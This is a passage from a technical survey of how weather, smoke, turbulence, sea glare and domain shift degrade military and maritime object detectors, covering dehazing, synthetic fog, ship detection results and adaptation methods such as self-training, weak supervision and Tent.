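| YOLOv5 | 53.8 | −0.5 to +14.3 | 45.5 | 0 to +7.9 |
| YOLOX | 49.9 | −4.0 to +1.7 | 28.7 | −0.1 to +15.4 |

The scores are for vehicles. The study gives no score for the same detectors in clean air, so the table cannot show how much the smoke reduced accuracy. The study also doesn't break the scores down by transmission, although the lasers recorded it. There were only two lasers, and in patchy smoke their readings may not match the smoke in front of the camera. The experiment itself also caused errors for YOLOX, which often misidentified as vehicles the small black-and-white boards that the team had set up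 to measure the smoke.

The drone and the robot also carried thermal cameras, but the published tests use only visible images. An older trial, *Obscuration effects of smoke clouds*, aimed thermal imagers in two bands and two laser rangefinders at tactical targets about 600 meters away. The effects differed significantly from one smoke event to another, so results from a single cloud may not hold for others.

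### Whether to restore the image first

Dehazing software tries to undo the fog equation. It estimates A and t and computes

J = [I − A × (1 − t)] ÷ t.

For the truck at 1 kilometer, this turns the difference of 6 gray levels back into 40. But it also divides the camera's noise by 0.14, so noise of 2 levels becomes 14. The truck is no easier to tell from the noise than before. Dehazing can still help a detector trained on clear images, because the restored image looks more like its training images.

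Dehazing mostly helped in the Army trial. Three methods designed for uniform haze raised AP50 on the drone images by an average of 2.3 points across the four detectors, while three designed for patchy haze raised it by 7.5. The researchers' own method did best, with a gain of 10.6 points. They had built it to concentrate on the corners of the image, where most of the smoke in their data lay, so its advantage may not carry over to other smoke.

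How good a dehazed image looks is a poor guide to how well it will work for detection. *FogDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenes with matching clear and foggy frames, compares three dehazers. One of them, an old method called the dark channel prior, produced images that were less similar to the clear frames than the foggy input was, by a standard measure of similarity, but it was the best or joint best dehazer for detection at every fog density. Training the detector on foggy images worked better than any dehazing. According to the study, this is because a detector trained on fog learns to use the faint evidence that remains in the image, while a dehazer cannot recover information lost to the fog.

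*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that image restoration consistently recovered part of the drone detection performance lost to fog, particularly when the fog was moderate or severe. That loss came more from missed drones than from false alarms. Dehazing, a form of restoration, can harm detection in clear images, which is the subject of *From Fog to Failure* (2025). An army that uses restoration should probably switch it on only when a measurement shows fog or smoke.

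### Artificial weather as test material

Most studies add simulated weather to clear images. The scene, targets and labels stay the same, so any change in score comes from the added weather. Recordings of natural fog seldom allow this comparison, and they usually lack visibility measurements. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) cites the lack of measurements as its reason for simulating visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 meters.

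Segonne and Duthon checked such a simulation against chamber fog. They measured the distance of every pixel in their clear images with a stereo camera, then applied the fog equation with the visibility recorded in the chamber. The order of difficulty was the same in simulated and chamber fog. People carrying nothing bulky were easiest to detect, and people with large objects such as umbrellas were hardest.

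The simulation was less accurate about the size of the loss, which it overstated by two thirds. At 70% overlap, the score was 65 in clear weather, 56 in chamber fog and 50 in simulated fog, so the chamber fog lowered the score by 9 points and the simulated fog by 15. Segonne and Duthon describe the difference as about 10%, but that compares the two fog scores, not the two losses. They blame the simulation's estimate of A, which they took from the brightest tenth of each image. The comparison was also with fog in a hall, not with natural fog over a kilometer of open country.

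Results from cruder simulations are harder to interpret. Levy Birkental and colleagues, for example, added ten levels of simulated fog to visible-light videos of drones filmed from the ground. Average precision fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, with most of the loss at light to moderate levels. Including foggy images in training raised average precision by up to 32 points, but it lowered the clear-air score by 9.1% and did not prevent a collapse in the thickest fog.

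The overall pattern matches the chamber results, with a steep early fall and then a limit that training cannot pass. The numbers do not correspond to any real visibility, because the software applied the thickest fog to the center of every frame, whatever the distance. The drones were mostly near the center because an operator had steered the camera to follow them. Levy Birkental and colleagues call the method a heuristic.

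The gap between artificial and chamber conditions may be wider for rain. An earlier drone study, which they cite, found that artificial torrential rain lowered its best detector's score by 50.6 points. Chamber rain did not lower YOLOv8's score on visible images of a nearby person and car. Small drones are much harder targets, so both results can be right, but streaks painted onto an image may also hide more than falling drops do.

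None of these studies ran several detectors in both artificial and real fog, so it is not known whether artificial weather ranks detectors correctly. There is reason to doubt it, because the order of Faster R-CNN and YOLOv5 in the drone images of the Army smoke depended on the overlap limit, and the gap between YOLO11 and DETR was much smaller in fog at short range than in heavy rain at 40 meters. A model that performs best in uniform, simulated fog may not do so in patchy smoke. The case for using artificial fog in training is stronger, and *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (Mohamed and Huang, 2026) trains a detector on it before training on real fog.

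### Turbulent air

Clear air over sun-heated ground can degrade an image without removing any light, because pockets of warm and cool air bend light by slightly different amounts. The refractive index structure constant, Cn², quantifies the strength of this effect. Engineers typically measure it with optical instruments as an average along the light's path, according to *Turbulence Strength Cn² Estimation from Video using Physics-based Deep Learning* (2024).

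The Fried parameter r₀ translates that strength into image sharpness. It is roughly the lens diameter beyond which a larger lens no longer gives a sharper image in a long exposure. For a flat (plane) wave of wavelength λ that crosses a distance L of uniform turbulence,

r₀ = (0.423 × k² × Cn² × L)^(−3/5), with k = 2π ÷ λ.

In green light, strong daytime turbulence (Cn² = 10⁻¹³ m^(−2/3)) along a horizontal path of 2 kilometers blurs the target by about 0.3 meters. In still air, a 10-centimeter lens could resolve details of about 1 centimeter at that distance. The blur estimate comes from a Fried parameter (r₀) of about 4 millimeters, which gives a blur angle of about λ ÷ r₀, or 0.15 milliradians.

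Such blur hides a gun barrel but leaves a truck recognizable as a large object. Turbulence should therefore make tanks and trucks hard to tell apart before it makes either hard to find. The blur estimate is on the high side, because light from a target 2 kilometers away spreads out as a sphere, and the formula for spherical waves gives about half as much blur.

Switching to thermal infrared helps less with turbulence than with smoke. At a wavelength of 10 micrometers, the same calculation gives a blur of 0.16 meters instead of 0.3. But even in still air, a 10-centimeter lens cannot resolve details much smaller than 0.2 meters at that wavelength and distance.

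A short exposure freezes the distortion from turbulent air, and video shows it changing from frame to frame. Each part of the image shifts by a different amount, so straight edges ripple and small objects seem to jump. A wind of 2 meters per second across a 10-centimeter lens largely replaces the pattern in a twentieth of a second. Motion-detection software may report false alarms along the edges of parked vehicles. Averaging frames steadies a motionless scene but leaves it blurred, and it smears anything that moves. A detector can also combine the sharper parts of several frames to recover detail that no single frame contains.

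Detectors can be trained to handle some of the rippling. *Object recognition in atmospheric turbulence scenes* (2022) uses a network whose filters can change shape to follow distorted edges, without restoring the image first. In *How to Augment for Atmospheric Turbulence Effects*, Uzun and Akagündüz (2024) distorted thermal images with three turbulence simulators, then trained three detectors with and without the distorted images. Training on distorted images significantly improved detection in turbulence and helped on undistorted images. The turbulent test images were also simulated, so the gain in real heat shimmer could be smaller.

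Real recordings with measured turbulence are scarce. A NATO group collected some at Valcartier in Canada in 2016, with controlled turbulence indoors and natural turbulence outdoors, and used them to compare image-processing methods. The shortage of measured turbulence strengths (Cn²) also makes it harder to estimate turbulence from video, so users often cannot judge from the video how far to trust the camera.

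Satellites looking down should suffer much less than cameras looking along the ground, because turbulence weakens quickly with height. But *Impact of Atmospheric Turbulence and Pointing Error on Earth Observation* (2026) reports that very weak turbulence clearly reduced the share of ships that two detectors found in simulated images. At the ground, that turbulence was about 2,000 times weaker than in the example above, and it would probably blur the scene by no more than a few centimeters. The study describes turbulence by how much it makes brightness fluctuate, and the drop in detections may come from the way the simulation adds those fluctuations. Without real satellite images taken in measured turbulence, the result is weak evidence that turbulence substantially affects detection from orbit.

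## Sea state, sun glint and haze in ship detection

Ships stand out clearly on a calm, open sea because it is one of the plainest backgrounds a camera can record. Wind can cover the same water with waves and foam within hours. The sun adds a band of glare, and haze hides the most distant ships. Close to shore, piers, rocks and buildings make the background almost as cluttered as a city.

### Waves and whitecaps

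Sea state is the general condition of the water's surface at a given place and time. Sailors often grade it on the Douglas scale, which runs from 0 to 9.

| Degree | Wave height | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | up to 0.1 m | calm |
| 2 | 0.1–0.5 m | smooth |
| 3 | 0.5–1.25 m | slight |
| 4 | 1.25–2.5 m | moderate |
| 5 | 2.5–4 m | rough |
| 6 | 4–6 m | very rough |
| 7–9 | above 6 m | high to phenomenal |

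Oceanographers usually report significant wave height, the average trough-to-crest height of the highest third of the waves. The largest of a thousand waves is typically almost twice that height.

Waves can completely hide a small boat from a low camera. Suppose the waves are 2 meters high and 60 meters apart, and an inflatable boat 1 kilometer away sits in a trough. If the camera is 3 meters above the water, as on a small drone boat, the crest in front of the inflatable hides everything there up to 1.9 meters above the water. With the camera on a 20-meter mast, that height falls to 1.4 meters, and from an aerial drone at 100 meters, the crest hides nothing. A boat that rises only 1 meter above the water would disappear from both lower cameras' view, then reappear about three seconds later when the next crest lifts it.

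Foam from breaking waves can also look like a boat. By a common empirical estimate, foam covers about 0.1% of the sea in a wind of 5 meters per second and 1% at 10 meters per second. If the foam formed patches of 10 square meters, roughly the size of a small motorboat seen from above, there would be about 100 patches per square kilometer in the lighter wind and 1,000 in the stronger one. Swell, the long waves that arrive from distant storms, can hide a boat without producing much foam, so wave height alone is a poor guide to the number of false alarms.

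### Glint, haze and the position of the camera

Sun glint is sunlight that the water reflects into the camera. Each small wave face acts as a tilted mirror and causes glint when a line perpendicular to it points halfway between the sun and the camera. If the sun is 60° above the horizon and the camera looks straight down, a wave face must tilt by 15° to cause glint. A long-established formula gives the mean square slope of the sea as about 0.003 + 0.005 × wind speed in meters per second. The typical tilt is therefore 9.5° at 5 meters per second and 13° at 10. A stronger wind thus spreads the glint over more of the image and dims its center.

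When the sun is 20° above the horizon, a camera looking straight down records almost no glint, because only waves tilted by 35° would reflect sunlight into it, and waves that steep are rare. A mast camera facing the same sun records a long, narrow band of glare running from the horizon toward the ship.

Within the band of sun glint, many pixels reach the highest value the camera can store. A white boat that also reaches this value has no contrast with the water, although a dark hull may remain visible as a silhouette. More training images could help a detector recognize silhouettes, but only a shorter exposure would make the white boat visible again. Glint affects mid-wave infrared images more than long-wave ones.

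Haze most affects cameras that look along the sea surface. With a visibility of 20 kilometers, about 14% of a ship's contrast remains at 10 kilometers. A satellite looking straight down through a haze layer 1.5 kilometers thick would keep about 75%. The main obstacles for satellites are cloud, which can block the view entirely, and the small number of pixels on each boat. A drone avoids most of the haze and most of the blocking by waves, but whitecaps and glint fill more of its view. For a camera on a ship's mast, the obstacles are waves that hide boats, haze at the horizon and, near land, buildings behind the target. On cameras closer to the water, spray on the lens can interrupt detection, as Maven's drone boats showed.

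### Satellite results offshore and inshore

The most detailed comparison of open water and coast comes from satellite radar. *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* (2026) used the public ship dataset SSDD to test SARVim, a network pretrained on about a million radar images. The scores are average precision, averaged over overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%.

| Ships in the image | Offshore | Inshore |
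|---|---|---|
| One | 79.6 | 79.5 |
| Two to four | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Five or more | 73.5 | 65.7 |
| All images | 74.8 | 68.4 |

In images with a single ship, the network scored the same inshore as offshore. It scored lower inshore only in crowded scenes, and that gap is uncertain because the test had just 13 crowded inshore images. AP50 on those images was still 95.2, so the network found nearly all the ships but drew less exact boxes around them. The study attributes the loss to the ranking of detections, but poor ranking should have lowered AP50 as well. SSDD's training images include harbors, so the gap probably reflects harder scenes more than unfamiliar ones.

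A simple brightness rule does much worse near land. The study selected the brightest tenth of pixels in each slightly smoothed image. This typically captured 78% of ship pixels offshore but only 36% inshore, because harbor structures also reflect radar strongly. Some trained detectors have similar trouble. *RSTNet* (2026) shows a harbor scene with five ships in which two older designs, RetinaNet and SSD, each found only one.

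The best ship detectors now have high overall scores. *SARES-DEIM* (2026) reports 96.7% precision and 96.2% recall on a large collection of ship images from two radar satellites. Such averages can be high even when results in harbors are weak, and they don't measure how well detectors handle glint, haze or cloud, which hardly affect radar.

Those effects are less well documented for optical satellites. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three small detectors on simulated satellite images with different amounts of blur, noise and detail. Pixel size had the most consistent effect, with scores generally lower at 2 meters per pixel than at 1 meter. Small to moderate degradation did not make scores collapse suddenly. The study did not vary glint, haze or cloud, so it cannot show how much they reduce accuracy.

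### Detection from drones and vessels

A moving boat often leaves a wake that is longer and easier to see than its hull, and a detector can learn to rely on it. *Hull First, Wake Second* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this reliance on about 10,000 images from aircraft, drones, ships and the shore. YOLO11-m, a standard detector, scored 57.3 on all vessels but 45.5 on those with little or no wake. When the researchers weakened the wakes, the detector's confidence in real vessels fell by 0.21 on average. This drop is stronger evidence than the difference in scores, because vessels without wakes may also be smaller or closer to shore.

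Using the same images, Wang and colleagues modified Faster R-CNN, an older design, so that it drew boxes from the hull alone and gave the wake only limited influence on confidence. Its score on vessels with little or no wake rose from 43.2 to 54.6, and false alarms on water that resembled a wake fell from 118 to 62. At least 11 of the missing points were therefore recoverable, though people had to outline the wakes by hand.

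The main public comparison for cameras on vessels is a series of competitions called MaCVi. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) describes a thermal contest in which teams had to find vessels and navigational objects such as buoys in images from German, British and Dutch waters. The winner scored 48.7 in average precision and 82.7 in AP50, compared with 31.4 and 63.1 for the organizers' standard detector. Small size was the main difficulty, since 63% of the objects covered less than 32 by 32 pixels. The winning system combined six detectors and took two to three minutes per image, which is far too slow to avoid a collision. The third-placed team gained 2.7 points by correcting inconsistent labels on wind turbines, the largest gain from any single technique in the contest.

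Another contest supplied color, thermal and laser-scanner data and scored how well each program outlined obstacles by day and by night. The winner's overlap score for moving obstacles fell from 78.8 by day to 35.4 at night, and the runner-up's fell from 70.3 to 7.4. Since the winner reached 35.4 with the same night data, much of the runner-up's loss came from its design or training.

Glare also seems to be partly a training problem. In a contest on labeling every pixel of a scene, the two best entries, both pretrained on very large photo collections, did worse overall than a specialized maritime program called PanSR but better when there were heavy reflections on the water. Kiefer and colleagues break these results down by light, reflections and weather, but not by measured wave height, so the results do not show at what sea state a detector begins to fail.

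The choice of metric also affects how good a model appears here, because water and sky are easy to label and fill most of each image. In a contest for small onboard computers, the winner's mean overlap across water, sky and obstacles was 93.8, but its F1 score for detecting moving obstacles was only 66.0. The next edition of the series has no contest on detecting surface vessels (Kiefer, Nallaguntla and colleagues, 2026, *5th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)*).

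### Infrared ships and synthetic seas

Infrared ship data is scarcer and less varied. *LSFDNet* (2025) describes an earlier public set of paired short-wave and long-wave images with only 28 ships, all 10 to 12 kilometers away against monotonous backgrounds. The paper adds 1,205 image pairs taken near the shore. Results on one kind of infrared scene transfer poorly to others. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) found that the scores of one detector, RPCANet, dropped significantly on images of tiny ships seen from space.

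Westlake (2021) tried to fill the gap with simulation in *The Application of Deep Learning Algorithms to Longwave Infrared Missile Seekers*, a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University in Britain funded by the missile maker MBDA. Westlake built computer models of nine classes of warship and a ferry, gave each model nine patterns of surface temperature, and rendered them from every direction, at ten distances from 1 to 10 kilometers and at three viewing angles. This produced 972,000 labeled long-wave infrared images.

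The simulator's sea was smooth, so Westlake added variety during training. A program replaced the water with one of 25 photographs of real seas and the sky with one of ten cloud photographs, then inserted coasts, icebergs, wind turbines or other structures from another 30. It rescaled the photographs' brightness to plausible temperatures and randomly cropped and flipped them. Because all the seas came from the same 25 photographs, the number of ship images is a poor measure of how varied the seas were.

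To test detection on real footage, Westlake filmed a Belgian frigate leaving the naval base at Devonport in southwest England. The 940 frames contain a rocky shore, a buoy, buildings and reflections on the water. The detector, YOLOv3, was pretrained to find everyday objects in ordinary photographs.

| Training images | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic ships, plain scenes | 100% | 11.0% | 0.198 |
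| Synthetic ships, varied scenes | 100% | 69.2% | 0.818 |
| Varied scenes and 8,343 real photographs of ships | 98.6% | 90.7% | 0.945 |

Training on varied scenes gave much better results than training on plain ones. Adding only the seas, only the skies or only the background objects also helped, so the gain did not depend on the sea photographs alone. On the synthetic images themselves, the varied scenes lowered the F-score by 5.5 points, so a team that compared the training sets by their synthetic scores would have chosen the wrong one.

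The last row reflects training on both synthetic images and real visible-light photographs of the same ten ship classes. The photographs raised the best score only after Westlake adjusted their brightness and contrast to match the infrared test frames. Westlake also used those frames to choose the best stage of training. With synthetic images alone, the F-score fell from 0.818 to 0.667 when training continued for another eight rounds. With the adjusted photographs added, it fell by no more than about 5%, so a score of around 0.9 was likely even without a lucky stopping point.

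The test covered only one ship on one departure, filmed by one camera on land beside a channel 500 meters wide. Its 940 similar frames provide far less evidence than 940 separate encounters would. Results from sheltered water are also weak evidence of performance in rough seas, and a camera on a headland does not move like one on a missile. The detection result is more impressive because the training images did not include the frigate's class, but the detector regularly misclassified the ship as a destroyer. The experiment is good evidence that varied synthetic scenes can help a detector find a real ship against a cluttered coast, but it does not show that 25 photographs can represent the sea in general.

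### Remedies and their limits

A glint mask uses the positions of the sun and camera, and an estimate of the wind, to predict where glare will appear. The software then ignores that area or requires a higher confidence score there. This removes false alarms but also discards real boats. If the mask covers a fifth of the image, it can hide about a fifth of the boats. An enemy who knows where the sun is can also approach from that direction.

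A correctly turned polarizing filter can block nearly all sun glint reflected from water at about 53° from the perpendicular, because light reflected at that angle vibrates almost entirely in one direction. The benefit shrinks quickly at other angles. At 85°, typical for a mast camera facing a low sun, the filter weakens glint by only about 15% relative to unpolarized light from a ship. For a satellite looking straight down with the sun 60° high, the reduction is about 10%. Polarizing filters are therefore most useful on drones whose viewing angle can be adjusted.

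Tracking over several frames helps distinguish boats from whitecaps, which soon disappear. Suppose a detector reports a boat in 60% of frames and mistakes a given patch of waves for a boat in 10%. If the software confirms a boat only after detections in at least three of five frames, it finds the boat 68% of the time and falsely confirms one in the waves less than 1% of the time. This calculation assumes independent frames, so they must be seconds apart; thirty frames from a single second would mostly show the same whitecap. Longer gaps make it harder to match a moving boat from one frame to the next, especially if the camera is also rolling.

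Satellites rarely provide more than a few images of the same water. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (2026) used onboard satellite processing to match vessels between pairs of images, with precision and recall above 80% for all but one pair. It used a length threshold of 60 meters, so the result is little evidence of how well the method works on small boats.

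Tracking does not remove rocks and piers, because they persist from frame to frame as ships do. Near land, software can separate land from water before it looks for ships. *Scene-aware SAR ship detection guided by unsupervised sea-land segmentation* (2025) takes this approach and scored 91.8 in AP50 on radar images, about 2.6 points above the next best method. An error in the land-water boundary could remove a ship moored at a pier. Nautical charts can account for fixed objects such as buoys. In a MaCVi contest on matching buoys in an image to their chart markers, the winning entry had 92% precision but found only 69% of the buoys.

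Radar is the best supplement to cameras when glint, haze or cloud blocks their view. Small boats are harder to detect by radar because rough water reflects more of the signal and a wooden or rubber hull reflects little. Kononov (2025), in *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR*, calculates the weakest radar reflection a satellite could detect at a chosen false alarm rate, so designers can check whether it would detect small ships before they build it. When the SARVim study added moderate artificial radar noise to its test images, average precision fell from 74.1 to 53.6, though AP50 was still 91.8. A satellite may also pass only every few hours, and a warship that switches on its own radar can reveal its position.

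## Adapting models to bad weather, night and new terrain

Adapting a model can recover part of the accuracy it loses in a new environment, and the methods differ mainly in the data they need. Before a war, an army may have no images of the region, or only color images even though its drones carry thermal cameras. After a few flights it has plenty of unlabeled images, but labeling them takes much longer.

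| Method | Data needed from the deployment environment |
|---|---|
| Augmentation and generated images | none, or images from another kind of camera |
| Domain adaptation | unlabeled images |
| Weak supervision | images with cheap labels, such as "contains a vehicle" |
| Retraining | images with full labels |
| Test-time adaptation | only the images the model is processing |

### Altered and generated training images

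Augmentation adds altered copies of existing images to the training set. Most changes are simple, such as flipping an image or adjusting its brightness, but some can prepare a model for a specific physical change. Eker and colleagues inverted thermal images at random, so their detector trained about equally on hot objects shown as bright and as dark. This should help when thermal contrast reverses between day and night, but not at crossover.

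Image generators can add things that simple alterations cannot, such as leaves or snow. They work best for things that appear often in ordinary photographs. In Stein and colleagues' camouflage tests, training with generated images raised the detector's score on vehicles under netting from 60.4 to 74.8 mAP. On vehicles under multispectral covers, a specialized military product, the same images lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. The team then fine-tuned the generator on 14 pairs of images of these covers and doubled the share of generated images in training. The score on the covers rose to 79.8, but the score over all types of camouflage fell from 69.9 to 64.9. Synthetic seasons also gave mixed results in drone detection.

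Generated images can also help when real ones are scarce. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate generator for each of 15 types of military vehicle, using eight photographs per type, and produced 150 new images of each. Adding these raised the detector's AP50 from 62.9 to 70.9. With 24 real photographs per type, the gain shrank to 2.8 points, from 83.1 to 85.9. Images rendered from 3D models of the vehicles helped more in both cases, raising AP50 to 77.8 and 87.9.

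Sixteen extra real photographs of each vehicle thus added 20 points, far more than the generated images did. The training and test photographs came from the same web collection, so the study measures how well generated images make up for a small training set. It doesn't test whether they prepare a detector for new terrain.

### Infrared images made from color ones

Eker and colleagues tested generated images in a situation that armies often face, where they have color footage of a region but no thermal footage. They trained several image translators on matching color and thermal pictures from three drone datasets, then used them to convert labeled color images from two other datasets, Kust4K and VTUAV, into artificial thermal images. They trained a detector on these and the real thermal images from the first three datasets, and tested it on real thermal images from Kust4K and VTUAV. Only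 the comparison in the last row used real thermal images from those two datasets for training. The scores are mAP, averaged over three training runs.

| Images added to the training set | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| Color images | 57.1 | 30.1 |
| The same images in gray | 59.3 | 33.7 |
| Generated infrared, three versions of each image | 60.1 | 38.4 |
| Generated infrared, in the styles of three datasets | 59.3 | 40.6 |
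| Gray and generated infrared, best mixture | 62.4 | 41.6 |
| Real infrared | 67.5 | 52.3 |

The best translator combined Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with ControlNet, an add-on that keeps the layout of the original picture. Its images added 9.3 points to the detector's score on Kust4K and 12.8 points on VTUAV. These gains are 56% and 48% of what real thermal images would have added.

Much of that gain came from turning the color images gray, which adds no information about heat. This alone recovered 51% of the recoverable loss on Kust4K and 30% on VTUAV, presumably by exposing the detector to the local roads, viewing angles and vehicle sizes. The translator added less than a point on Kust4K and nearly five points on VTUAV, where the drones had flown much lower than in most of the original training images.

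A color image doesn't show whether an engine has been running or how long the sun has warmed a road, so the translator can only reproduce thermal patterns from its training pairs, about 95% of which came from one dataset. Night scenes are probably underrepresented, because the team discarded pairs it couldn't align and dark color images were the hardest to align. The method removes the need for a thermal flight, but someone still has to label the color images because it reuses the boxes drawn on them.

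One image translator, based on a general image-editing model, lowered the detector's score by 4.5 points on both datasets. It sometimes moved the vehicles, so the boxes from the color image no longer fit them. Even a small shift makes the label wrong when a vehicle is only a few pixels wide.

### Learning from unlabeled images

Unlabeled deployment images are usually easy to get, and researchers have developed two main ways to use them. Feature alignment trains a network so that its features no longer reveal which environment an image came from. In the version that Ganin and Lempitsky introduced in 2015, a small extra classifier tries to guess the environment from the features. Its training signal reaches the rest of the network with the sign reversed, which amounts to minimizing

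L = L_labeled − λ × L_environment,

where L_labeled is the ordinary error on labeled images, L_environment is the extra classifier's error, and λ sets the balance. Alignment can go wrong if the mix of objects differs. When half the training images contain trucks and the deployment images show almost nothing but forest, making the two sets of features match can push some forest into the region that means "truck".

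Self-training uses the model's own predictions as labels. Many current versions use a slowly changing teacher model, an idea that Tarvainen and Valpola proposed in 2017. For a detector, the steps are typically these:

1. Train a detector on labeled images and make two copies, a teacher and a student.
2. Run the teacher on an unlabeled deployment image. Keep the boxes above a confidence threshold, such as 0.8, and treat them as labels.
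3. Train the student on a strongly altered version of the same image, along with ordinary labeled images, to reduce L = L_labeled + λ × L_self. The term L_self measures how far the student's output differs from the teacher's labels.
4. Move the teacher slightly toward the student, θ_teacher ← α × θ_teacher + (1 − α) × θ_student, where θ stands for a model's internal numbers and α is close to 1, for example 0.999. Return to step 2.

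Suppose the teacher labels a patch as a truck and the student gives "truck" a probability of 60%. The student's raw score, the log-odds of "truck", is then 0.41. The loss is −ln 0.60 = 0.51, and its slope with respect to the raw score is 0.60 − 1 = −0.40. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step raises the raw score to 0.61 and the probability to 65%.

The update is computed the same way if the patch shows a rock. The student becomes more confident that the rock is a truck, the teacher's weights move toward the student's, and the wrong label is more likely to clear the threshold next time. A higher threshold removes some wrong labels, but it also drops trucks that are distant or half hidden. Training normally treats everything outside a box as background, so the student then learns to ignore those trucks.

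### The ACDC benchmark, 2021 to 2026

*ACDC* made it possible to test these methods in real bad weather. Annotators assigned the pixels of 4,006 images to 19 classes such as road, car and person, and the score is the overlap between predicted and true areas, averaged over the classes. The original study used eight methods to adapt networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in good daytime weather, to unlabeled images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The score was 38.0 without adaptation, and six of the eight methods lowered it. The best method, which transfers coarse color and brightness patterns from the bad-weather images to the labeled ones, reached 45.7. A network trained on 100 labeled bad-weather images scored 47.1, and one trained on all 1,600 scored 55.3.

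Methods have since improved a great deal. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raised the score of the same basic network to 58.7. Its method pastes human-labeled objects from clear images into bad-weather ones, so every mixed image contains some labels that are certainly right. A second program learns which classes to paste. With a stronger network the method scored 72.9, although several earlier methods had already passed 72.

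The 58.7 is higher than the 55.3 that full labels gave in 2021, but it doesn't show that labels are unnecessary. Five years of better training recipes probably explain part of the difference, and Kay and colleagues traced similar results in detection to comparison models with weaker designs and training. The method also builds on Refign, an earlier method that uses a clear-weather picture of each place as well as the bad-weather image.

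Pretraining now works about as well as adaptation on this benchmark. *Causal-Tune* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the foundation model DINOv2 and trained only on clear-weather street scenes. Its network averaged 72.0 on ACDC's validation images, while Wang, Chen and colleagues scored 72.7 on the same images after adapting to ACDC. The two studies average over conditions differently, so the small difference means little. The *Causal-Tune* network still did worst at night, scoring 56.2 compared with 75 to 81 in rain, snow and fog.

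Adapting a strong model can still help, though often only modestly. *FRIEREN* (2025) reports that a network's score fell from 81.9 on Cityscapes to 61.9 on ACDC, and that adapting it with unlabeled images recovered 4.2 points.

### Cheap labels, from New Zealand to Utah

A person can say whether an image contains a vehicle faster than they can draw boxes around the vehicles. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025), Fang, Jeon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, the US Army Research Laboratory and Florida State University tested how well such yes-or-no labels help detectors adapt to a new region. They trained car detectors on aerial photographs of Selwyn, New Zealand, or on DOTA, a public collection of overhead images, and tested them on images of Utah, which has sandier, rockier ground and more off-road vehicles than Selwyn.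 All the images had a resolution of 12.5 centimeters per pixel.

The method fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on images from New Zealand and Utah to generate new Utah scenes with cars. For each word of the prompt, the generator also produces a map of the pixels that word affected, and the map for "car" shows roughly where the cars are. These maps contain little color or texture, so they look much alike for both regions. A detector trained to find cars in the New Zealand maps can therefore find them in the Utah maps too. Its detections become the labels for the generated Utah images, which are used to train the final detector. The table gives AP50, which here counts a detection as correct if its center is within about 1.5 meters of the car's.

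| Detector | New Zealand only | Adapted to Utah | DOTA only | Adapted to Utah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 53.1 | 69.3 | 52.5 | 75.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 63.2 | 68.8 | 57.6 | 68.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 62.9 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 75.7 |
| ViTDet | 55.7 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 67.1 |

The gains range from 4 to 23 points. Training on real, fully labeled Utah images raised every detector's score by at least 25.7 points over training on New Zealand images. The method therefore achieved at most 63% of that improvement for ViTDet and at most 22% for YOLOv5.

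Methods that used only unlabeled Utah images mostly lowered detectors' scores. Fang and colleagues tried five of them from both starting points, and nine of the ten scores were lower than those of the same type of detector without adaptation. One method cut Faster R-CNN's score from 53.1 to 29.0. This fits the early ACDC results and suggests that even a yes-or-no label can prevent many of the errors that self-training would otherwise reinforce.

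Yes-or-no labels may save little labor in this case. The team cut the photographs into tiles 14 meters wide, and marking the center of a car in such a tile takes hardly longer than answering yes or no. There were over two million tiles for training in Utah, and the researchers had marked the cars themselves. They hope a vision-language model will eventually supply the yes-or-no labels, which would remove the human work.

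A picture of the same place in good weather is another form of supervision that takes little effort to collect. For ACDC, a car drove each route again on a clear day, and software matched the images by GPS. A method that used these pairs raised one network's score from 43.7 to 48.7, while full labels raised it to 65.3. Drones can easily repeat a route, so military users could collect such pairs without labeling the images.

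### Retraining with full labels

Retraining is the most dependable method and the one Maven's suppliers used in Ukraine. Its main drawback is the time needed to label images. ACDC's annotators needed 3.3 hours per image, so the first 100 images took about 330 hours and gained 9 points, while the other 1,500 took about 5,000 hours and gained another 8. Drawing boxes takes far less time than labeling every pixel, but the returns probably diminish in a similar way.

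New images can help even if they don't match the deployment conditions exactly. In the ACDC tests, a network trained only on rain scored about 20 points higher in fog, snow and darkness than one trained on clear-weather Cityscapes images. Some of that gain must come from the camera and Swiss roads that all the ACDC images share.

Adding the new images to the old ones seems better than replacing them. An HRNet network trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together scored 81.2 on the clear Cityscapes images and 74.8 on ACDC, compared with 80.4 and 75.0 for separate networks trained on each dataset. A single HRNet trained on all four bad conditions scored 75.0, while four networks that were each trained on one condition scored 70.9, so a team probably doesn't need to switch models whenever the weather changes.

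### Adapting to the live stream

If a model meets fog for the first time in flight, it can only adapt to the images it is processing. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed making the model more confident, on the grounds that confident predictions tend to be more accurate. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted class probabilities p_c,

H = −Σ p_c × ln p_c,

which is zero when one class has a probability of 1. The method changes only the network's normalization layers, which contain less than 1% of its adjustable numbers. For each batch of images, it works as follows:

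1. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every feature x over the batch, and use these instead of the values from training: x̄ = (x − μ) ÷ σ.
2. Rescale the feature to γ × x̄ + β and make the predictions.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions.
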